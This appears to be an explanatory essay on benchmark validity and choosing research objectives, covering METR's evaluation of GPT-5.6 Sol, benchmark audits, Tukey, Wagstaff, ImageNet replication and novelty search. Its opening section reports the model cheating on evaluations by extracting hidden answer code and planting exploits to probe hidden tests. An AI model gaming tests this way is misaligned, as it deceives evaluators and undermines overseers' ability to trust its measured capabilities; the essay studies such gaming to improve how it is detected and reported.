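In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it could not get a reliable result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR counts a run as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained. METR calculated the time horizon in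 three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

How an evaluator scores cheating runs can strongly affect a model's measured time horizon, the task length at which its success rate is 50 percent. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 percent if the cheating runs count as failures, 50 percent if the evaluator leaves them out, and 70 percent if they count as successes. Depending on that choice, these tasks could be longer than the model's horizon, exactly at it or shorter.

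Counting the runs in which the model cheated as failures makes the questionable assumption that it couldn't have solved any of those tasks honestly. Leaving them out assumes that it would have done about as well as on similar tasks where it didn't cheat, which is too generous if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. For GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving them out also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the confidence interval was so wide. Counting the runs as successes measures whether the model can pass the test by any means, which isn't what METR wanted to know.

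METR doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It usually counts cheating as failure, so 11.3 hours is the value to compare with its earlier results, which it left unchanged. Transformer puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos by that measure. The comparison may still be unfair to a model that cheats a lot, because the model gets no credit for tasks it cheated on but could have solved honestly.

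If METR had published only the first row, readers would have seen an interval of 5 to 40 hours and had no reason to suspect that another reasonable scoring rule gives 71 hours. A confidence interval covers only the uncertainty that remains after someone has chosen a scoring rule. The best way to decide between the values would be to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks, although this could be slow if the model keeps finding new loopholes.

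METR is an outside evaluator, but it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says it understood the review to be a check for confidential information, and that the review changed none of its conclusions. It acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information. METR still judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, but it based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, so the judgment is less independent than the three values.

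### Replacing a retired benchmark

Some benchmarks need replacing because models already score close to the maximum, even if the tasks are sound. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the traditional design as text-only tasks that are easy to grade, take human experts a few hours, and are done better by those experts than by AI systems. It argues that this design no longer works and that new benchmarks should give up at least one of these features. They could use images, set much longer tasks, accept answers that need expert judgment, or pose problems that no person has solved, all of which take more time and money.

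Harder grading would bring back some of the problems with judges described in the previous section. One suggestion is to use existing systems for judging people's work. In 2025, for example, the official judges of the International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria they used for contestants' solutions.

Unsolved problems also make contamination easier to handle, because there is no solution for a model to memorize. Epoch AI has released a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, none of which had a known solution as of August 2026. If someone solves a problem before a later model's training data ends, Epoch can drop it and compare all the models on the rest. Stating this rule at the start is a good idea, since nobody yet knows which models it will favor.

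### How often benchmark papers check their own validity

Audits like these take a lot of work, and a benchmark's users usually have to rely on what its developers report. Bean and colleagues reviewed what developers report about construct validity, or whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, mostly from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out irrelevant ones, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts reviewed these by hand and found 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models.

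| What the paper includes | Share of 445 papers |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| A comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions covered concepts with disputed meanings, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3 percent drew all of their tasks from readily available data. Almost every paper had a weakness in at least one area.

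The lack of uncertainty estimates matters most for small benchmarks. A score of 72.5 percent on the 41 private problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4 has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so two models a few points apart may be equally good.

These counts are approximate, because two reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The review also records whether a paper gave evidence of validity, not whether the evidence was convincing. It leaves out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, which may be better or worse.

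Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, including held-back tasks, tests for contamination and an analysis of the models' errors.

### What a paper should state

For a benchmark that modifies an older one, Bean and colleagues recommend explaining the changes and comparing results on both versions. The same approach suits any paper whose authors discovered a fault in their objective midway, whether it was a benchmark, a grader or a reward function. The paper should state:

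- Which version produced each result, along with settings that affect the score, such as time limits. "FrontierMath Tier 4" alone could mean the original 50 problems or the current 43.
- What changed, when and why. This includes how many tasks the authors corrected or removed, who found the fault, and whether they had already seen how the change would affect their own method's score.
- Which results predate the change. The authors should rescore or rerun these if they can, and otherwise keep them in a separate table. If the objective was a training reward, rescoring isn't enough, because a policy trained on the old reward may have learned to exploit its faults. The paper then needs to say which policies trained on which reward.
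- How the authors defined and detected gamed runs, how many they found, and how they scored them. If another reasonable scoring rule would change the conclusion, the paper should give both results.

If the authors know roughly how many tasks are broken but not which ones, they can report the lowest and highest possible scores on the sound tasks, as in the SWE-bench Pro calculation.

None of this needs much space. With invented details, a complete statement might read:

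> We used version 1 of the benchmark until March 3, when we found that 25 of its 210 tasks had tests that rejected correct answers. We corrected 15 tasks and removed 10 before seeing any new scores. We then reran every model except Model A, which is no longer available, and we list its version 1 score separately. Two of us read all 600 runs by the best model and found 12 that gamed the tests. The model's score is 61 percent if we count those runs as failures and 63 percent if we count them as successes.

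## Whether a better question is worth more than a better score

A team can fix every flaw in its benchmark and still work on a question whose answer helps nobody. Some researchers therefore argue that choosing the question matters more than raising the score on a task someone else set. This general claim is hard to test because nobody can rerun a field's history with different questions, but a team can measure whether its own higher scores bring it closer to its goal.

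### What a gain in score is worth

As before, V is the proxy and U the intended goal. A gain in V is worth only what carries over to U:

gain in U = carry-over rate × gain in V.

At a rate of 0.1, a 20-point gain in V raises U by 2 points, while at a rate of 0.8, a 4-point gain raises it by 3.2. The rate depends mostly on which task the team chose, so changing the task can raise U more than a long effort to improve the score.

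Even a real gain in U may not matter. Wagstaff (2012), in *Machine Learning that Matters*, points out that 80 percent accuracy might be good enough for classifying irises, but someone about to eat a wild mushroom might want 99 percent or more. A method that improves accuracy from 85 to 90 percent may be useless for both tasks, since 85 percent was already enough for the irises and 90 percent is still too low for the mushrooms.

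The best-known version of the claim comes from the statistician John Tukey. Tukey (1962), in *The Future of Data Analysis*, preferred "an approximate answer to the right question" to an exact answer to the wrong one. A standard formula shows when this is good advice:

average squared error = bias² + noise².

Suppose the answer to the wrong question has a bias of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while the answer to the right question has no bias and a standard deviation of 2. Their mean squared errors are 9.01 and 4, so the answer to the right question is better. More data would reduce its noise but not the other answer's bias. If that bias were only 1, the answer to the wrong question would have an error of 1.01 and would be the better choice until more data brought the other error below that. Tukey's advice therefore depends on how much the answers to the two questions differ.

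### Arguments for changing the question

Tukey thought that statisticians concentrated too much on the late stages of a problem, when they choose a precise criterion and look for the technique that is best by it. He considered any such criterion inadequate because it was precise. He urged colleagues to give more credit to the early stages, when someone recognizes the problem and people try a few techniques and compare them roughly. He quoted George Kimball, who had often seen a "best" solution do worse than one that included a variable nobody had suspected.

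Tukey argued this from experience and gave no data. He also saw some value in optimization, which can sharpen ideas as long as nobody takes the result too literally. For example, calculus students learn that a sphere holds the most for its surface area, but nobody objects to milk bottles having other shapes.

Wagstaff reports that 148 of 152 papers from a leading machine learning conference in 2011 included experiments. Only one of the 148 interpreted its results in terms of the field the data came from, and 34 used only synthetic data and datasets from one popular archive. Wagstaff asks what machine learning's own objective function is, and suggests measuring money saved, lives preserved or effort reduced. The paper proposes six challenges of this kind, including $100 million saved through better decisions and a 50 percent reduction in cybersecurity break-ins.

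The survey shows that researchers rarely reported whether their gains mattered outside machine learning, but the gains may still have mattered. In 2012, the year Wagstaff's paper appeared, a neural network succeeded on ImageNet, a large image classification benchmark. *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) recounts how this result sped up the adoption of neural networks for vision, speech and language. An estimate of the network's practical value in 2012 would probably have missed most of this effect.

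In *The Second Half* (2025), Shunyu Yao, who builds language-model agents, argues that questions have recently become more valuable relative to methods. For decades, inventing a method was harder than defining a task, and a good method worked on many tasks. By Yao's count, the paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, has over 160,000 citations, while the report on its main benchmark, a translation task, has about 1,300.

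According to Yao, one recipe now works for a wide range of tasks: train a model on huge amounts of text, let it reason before acting, and apply reinforcement learning. A researcher's specialized method might improve performance on one task by 5 percent, and the next general model might improve it by 30 percent without being designed for that task. Yao gives these figures as an illustration and cites no measurement.

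Yao therefore wants researchers to question how they set up tests as well as make the tasks harder. Most tests run an agent without human help and treat each task as independent. At work, an agent would have to consult people, and it could learn from earlier tasks. As an invented example, suppose two coding agents each work through ten problems in the same project. Agent A always has a 50 percent chance of success. Agent B starts at 40 percent and gains 4 points with each problem as it learns the project. A standard test resets the agents before every problem and scores A at 50 percent and B at 40. If they keep what they learn, A still averages 50 percent but B averages 58. Making the standard test more precise would not show that B is the better choice for a long project.

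Later evidence supports Yao's prediction that models would soon master harder tests. Epoch AI points to GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions that challenged models for a remarkably long time but no longer does. Lotfi and colleagues cite a study of 60 language-model benchmarks, which found that near-maximum scores had become normal. The evidence that better tests would make AI more useful is weaker. Yao's main reason for thinking so was that AI had reached high levels in games, exams and competitions without much visible effect on GDP, but slow adoption by businesses could explain that too.

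### Ideas whose value appears later

Lotfi and colleagues make a different argument for questioning benchmarks, based on the biological concept of exaptation, in which a trait evolves for one function and later becomes important for another. Some bones in the jaws of early mammals, for example, became part of the middle ear. Research ideas can change function too, as when graphics chips turned out to be well suited to training neural networks. But if a field judges everything by benchmark scores, people may abandon ideas that score badly before anyone discovers what they are good for.

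One example is the LSTM, a network design for sequences that two researchers published in 1997. The field turned to another method that did better on the benchmarks of the time, and the LSTM received little attention for about a decade. It later powered widely used voice assistants.

Lotfi and colleagues think the danger is greater for research on whether AI systems are safe, interpretable and aligned with human values. Whether a photograph shows a bird doesn't depend on who evaluates it, but people still disagree about what "aligned" means, so a popular benchmark could settle the definition by default. This distinction seems right for broad concepts, but less so for many specific failures. For example, people can usually agree on whether an agent tampered with a test, even if they disagree about alignment.

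They would keep benchmarks, but they propose that conferences rank papers by several criteria separately and accept the best under each, so that a paper with a new idea and an ordinary score has a chance. Conferences could also choose at random among papers of nearly equal quality. Funders could support exploratory work for a limited time and later check what came of it. The field could also treat criticism of its own benchmarks, including audits like those in the previous section, as a central part of research.

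### Why fields rely on fixed metrics

The opposing argument is that research moves fastest after someone turns a vague aim into a number. Defining the number forces people to decide what they mean by success. An automatic score is also much cheaper and quicker than human judgment, so a researcher can try many ideas and keep the ones that help.

A score that is easy to compute on many cases lets researchers detect small improvements. Suppose a new method raises accuracy from 80 to 82 percent. With 10,000 test cases for each method, the standard error of the difference is about 0.6 points, so the improvement is larger than chance would easily explain. If experts can judge only 100 cases for each method, the standard error is about 5.5 points, and nobody could tell the improvement from luck. Ten such improvements would add up to a large advance, but researchers relying on the experts would have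 trouble knowing which changes to keep.

Shared metrics also let strangers build on each other's work. Lotfi and colleagues quote David Donoho's term for this, "frictionless reproducibility", the combination of shared data, shared code and open competition. They also quote Benjamin Recht's less flattering description of machine learning as a huge genetic algorithm that pursues goals where small steps improve the score and ignores other goals.

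Machine translation fits both descriptions. Researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but statistical methods dominated for many years because they had better tools and higher scores. Neural networks won on the benchmarks once computing power, data and training methods improved. The higher scores eventually went to the better approach, but rewarding the older methods may have delayed the work that made neural translation competitive.

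### New images for old benchmarks

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked whether long competition on a benchmark leaves a field with methods that suit only that benchmark. They made new test sets for ImageNet (10,000 images) and CIFAR-10 (2,000 images), a smaller image benchmark with ten categories. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, and used the new sets to test models from roughly a decade of research.

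Every model did worse on the new images. The table shows four, including the model with the highest original score on each benchmark.

| Benchmark and model | Accuracy on the original test | Accuracy on the new test |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, a VGG network | 93.0% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10, highest original score | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet, highest original score | 82.9% | 72.2% |

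On ImageNet, the best models' accuracy dropped by the equivalent of about five years of progress, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. If researchers had just been adapting their models to the old test images, newer models should have improved less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, the carry-over rates measured on real models were above one: each additional point on the original test went with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

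Rates above 1 are less impressive than they look, because the new tests were harder and left more errors to remove. Between the two CIFAR-10 models in the table, the error rate fell by 77 percent on the original test and 70 percent on the new one. Between the two ImageNet models, it fell by 61 and 50 percent. By this measure, most, but not quite all, of the improvement carried over.

Recht and colleagues attribute the lower scores mainly to slightly harder images. When they kept only the easiest of the new images, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level. A score of 83 percent therefore depends heavily on how the images were selected, but a comparison between two models depends on it much less, which helps anyone who uses a benchmark to choose between methods.

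The experiment doesn't test whether ImageNet measures the right task. The new photographs came from the same website and a similar period as the old ones, and people labeled them according to the same instructions. A robot's camera might produce very different images. Similarly, a new sample of patients might have preserved the ranking of the hospital's cost models without revealing that cost was the wrong target. Better ImageNet models have also tended to be better at related tasks, such as locating objects in a picture, which is separate evidence in ImageNet's favor. A team with a different use in mind would have to measure how well the improvements carry over to that use.

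### Can anyone recognize a better question in advance?

People who want better questions disagree about how to find them. Wagstaff recommends considering how many people a solution would affect and how good it would have to be. One of Wagstaff's examples is a system for detecting when a fetus is short of oxygen. Its developers worked with doctors and could judge the value of the question before they had an answer. They reported that the system could have caught half of the cases early enough to intervene, with a false positive rate of 7.5 percent.

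Lotfi and colleagues emphasize discoveries whose value nobody could have predicted. The mathematics behind backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a neural network, appeared in a 1970 master's thesis about rounding errors. Another researcher applied it to neural networks while trying to forecast politics. Someone choosing projects by their expected usefulness for AI would have passed over the thesis.

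If valuable questions are that hard to recognize, telling researchers to choose better ones isn't very helpful. Supporting a wide range of projects makes more sense, but its value depends on how often neglected ideas matter. Suppose a success is worth 100 times the cost of one project. A program that funds many projects then returns twice what it spends if 1 in 50 succeeds, but only half if 1 in 200 does. We can't judge which rate is closer to the truth from examples such as the LSTM, because people remember the neglected ideas that succeeded and forget most of the others.

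Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the discoveries that benchmarks prevented. They compare their case to protecting biodiversity without knowing which species will prove essential. They also argue that too little diversity is a worse mistake than too much, because too much wastes some effort while too little could lose something the field badly needs. This is a reasonable argument for supporting some exploratory work, but it doesn't establish how much.

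### Searching without an objective

A more radical response to a misleading objective is to ignore it during the search. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) tested this with novelty search, a method Lehman and Stanley had introduced in 2008. Evolutionary algorithms normally make random changes to a population of candidate solutions and use those that score higher on the objective to produce the next generation. Novelty search is an evolutionary algorithm that instead favors candidates that behave differently from earlier ones.

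A better question can help when an objective is deceptive, meaning that following it leads away from a solution. Lehman and Stanley's example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you try to pull your fingers out. You have to push them further in first, but an objective that measured how far out your fingers were would penalize that step.

A robot in a maze can face the same problem. Suppose a dead end comes within 2 meters of the goal, but the only route to the goal first leads away from it. Robot A stops in the dead end, while robot B reaches the first turn of the correct route, 12 meters from the goal. An objective based on distance to the goal scores A higher, so the search keeps producing robots that get stuck.

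A novelty score could be the average distance between a robot's final position and the nearest final positions of earlier robots. After many robots have stopped in the dead end, A might score only 0.1 meters. If few robots have reached the turn, B might score 5 meters. The search then builds on B, and B's successors spread further along the route, even though the score doesn't depend on the goal.

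In Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments, novelty search took significantly fewer trials than objective-based search to find robots that reached the goal. The result held when they recorded the robots' behavior in more detail. Novelty search also did better with a simulated two-legged robot, producing controllers that made it walk significantly farther. So a search can do better without a measure of progress than with a reasonable one.

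According to *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, the more ambitious an objective is, the less its score helps in choosing the next small step. If the problem is hard enough, perhaps none of the early steps will look like progress.

Still, these experiments don't show that researchers can do without a goal. The objective still defined success, because someone had to check whether a robot had reached the end of the maze. Someone also had to decide which differences in behavior counted as new. Recording where a robot stops helps in a maze, but it would help much less if the robot had to pick up a cup.

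Novelty search also works poorly when there are too many ways to be different. In a walled maze of 20 by 20 squares, a robot can stop in at most 400 places. Without outer walls, about 31,000 squares lie within 100 squares of the start, and the robots can keep finding new places without getting closer to the goal. *Evolutionary Algorithms using Combined Objective and Novelty*, a student project, tested mazes without outer walls and found that combining novelty with the objective was more efficient than using either alone. This is weak evidence by itself, but Lehman and Stanley also say that novelty search is not a cure-all.

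There are even more ways to try something different in a research field than in an open maze, and each attempt often takes months instead of a fraction of a second. Rewarding novelty alone would probably produce a lot of unusual but useless work. The experiments better support devoting some effort to unfamiliar approaches when progress has stopped, while keeping a way to recognize success.

### A rule for when to change the question

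A team deciding whether to reformulate its problem has to compare the progress it would give up with the progress it might gain. Suppose it has T months left. Continuing with the present question improves U by a each month. Setting up and testing a new question takes m months and succeeds with probability p. If it succeeds, U improves by b each month from then on. If it fails, the team returns to the old question. Changing is the better choice when

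p × (b − a) × (T − m) > a × m.

The left side is the expected extra progress after the trial, and the right side is the progress lost during it. If the new question would be r times as productive as the old one, so that r = b/a, the team should try it when

p > m ÷ ((r − 1) × (T − m)).

For example, if a trial takes 2 months and the new question would be 3 times as productive, a team with 12 months left needs a 10 percent chance of success to justify the trial. With 4 months left, it needs a 50 percent chance. It therefore makes sense to try new questions early in a project and be more cautious near the end. If work on the present question no longer improves U, the team loses nothing by trying another.

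The team can estimate a by scoring several saved versions of its system on a gold measure. Suppose four versions score 60, 65, 70 and 75 on V, and 40, 43, 44 and 44 on U. The carry-over rate has fallen from 0.6 to 0.2 to 0. If the team used the average over the whole period, 0.27, it could wrongly conclude that more work on V is still worthwhile. The recent rate is a better guide, although the team should check that the decline isn't just noise.

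Nobody can measure p and r beforehand, and people tend to be too optimistic about their own new ideas. The formula is most useful for showing how confident a team would have to be. It also helps to write down, before the trial, what result would make the team go back to the old question.

| What the team finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| Faulty tasks or a bad grader distort V, but the question is sound | Repair the measurement first |
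| Recent gains carry over, and a further gain in U would be useful | Keep improving, unless a new question passes the test above |
| U is already good enough for its purpose | Stop, or move to another problem |
| Recent gains don't carry over, and the team has a new question it can test | Try it for a fixed time |
| Recent gains don't carry over, and the team has no new question | Study the failures, talk to users and try varied approaches for a fixed time |
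| Nobody has measured U | Build a small gold measure before deciding |

### The rule applied to protein folding

Boge's *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning* describes the protein folding problem, which contains several questions. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists want to know which forces determine the shape, how the protein folds so quickly, and how to predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids. AlphaFold2, a model whose predictions contributed to a Nobel Prize in 2024, answers only the last question. The main part of its loss measures how far the predicted atoms are from their true positions, and no part of the loss concerns how the protein folds.

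A research group with a similar model and a year of funding left might work for chemists who need to know the shapes of proteins. In that case, accurate positions are close to the intended goal, and the group should keep improving them until they are good enough for the chemists' work.

If the group wants to understand how proteins fold, it first needs to know whether more accurate predictions help. Boge describes an experiment by Roney and Ovchinnikov that suggests a way to find out. They gave AlphaFold2 one sequence at a time, so it couldn't use the comparisons between related proteins that it normally relies on. With each sequence they included a decoy, a possible but usually incorrect structure. AlphaFold2's confidence correlated very strongly with how close the decoy was to the real structure. Roney and Ovchinnikov concluded that it had learned an energy function, a formula that favors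 the protein's natural shape. If they are right, AlphaFold2 also learned something about the forces involved in folding by training on shapes.

The group could run the same test on saved versions of its own model. If the versions that predict shapes more accurately also judge decoys better, work on accuracy may still be improving what the model captures about the forces. If the judgments have stopped improving, the group could try a new question, such as predicting how quickly different proteins fold. Laboratories can measure folding speeds, so the group could check the predictions.

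Suppose the trial would take 2 of the 12 months. If the group thinks the new question would advance its understanding 4 times as fast, the trial is worthwhile if its chance of success is at least about 7 percent. If the group expects only 1.5 times the progress, the chance must be at least 40 percent. The group might count the trial as a success if its model predicts the folding speeds of new proteins better than a simple formula based on their length. Even then, the group would have to study how the model makes its predictions, since an accurate forecast of speed doesn't explain why a protein folds quickly.

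AlphaFold2 also shows what a narrow question can achieve. Its developers worked on the part of the problem that had a precise score, and gave biologists accurate structures while leaving the questions about forces and speed largely open. Boge isn't very worried when researchers make such a choice knowingly, but considers it much worse when they don't realize that their objective no longer serves their research aim.
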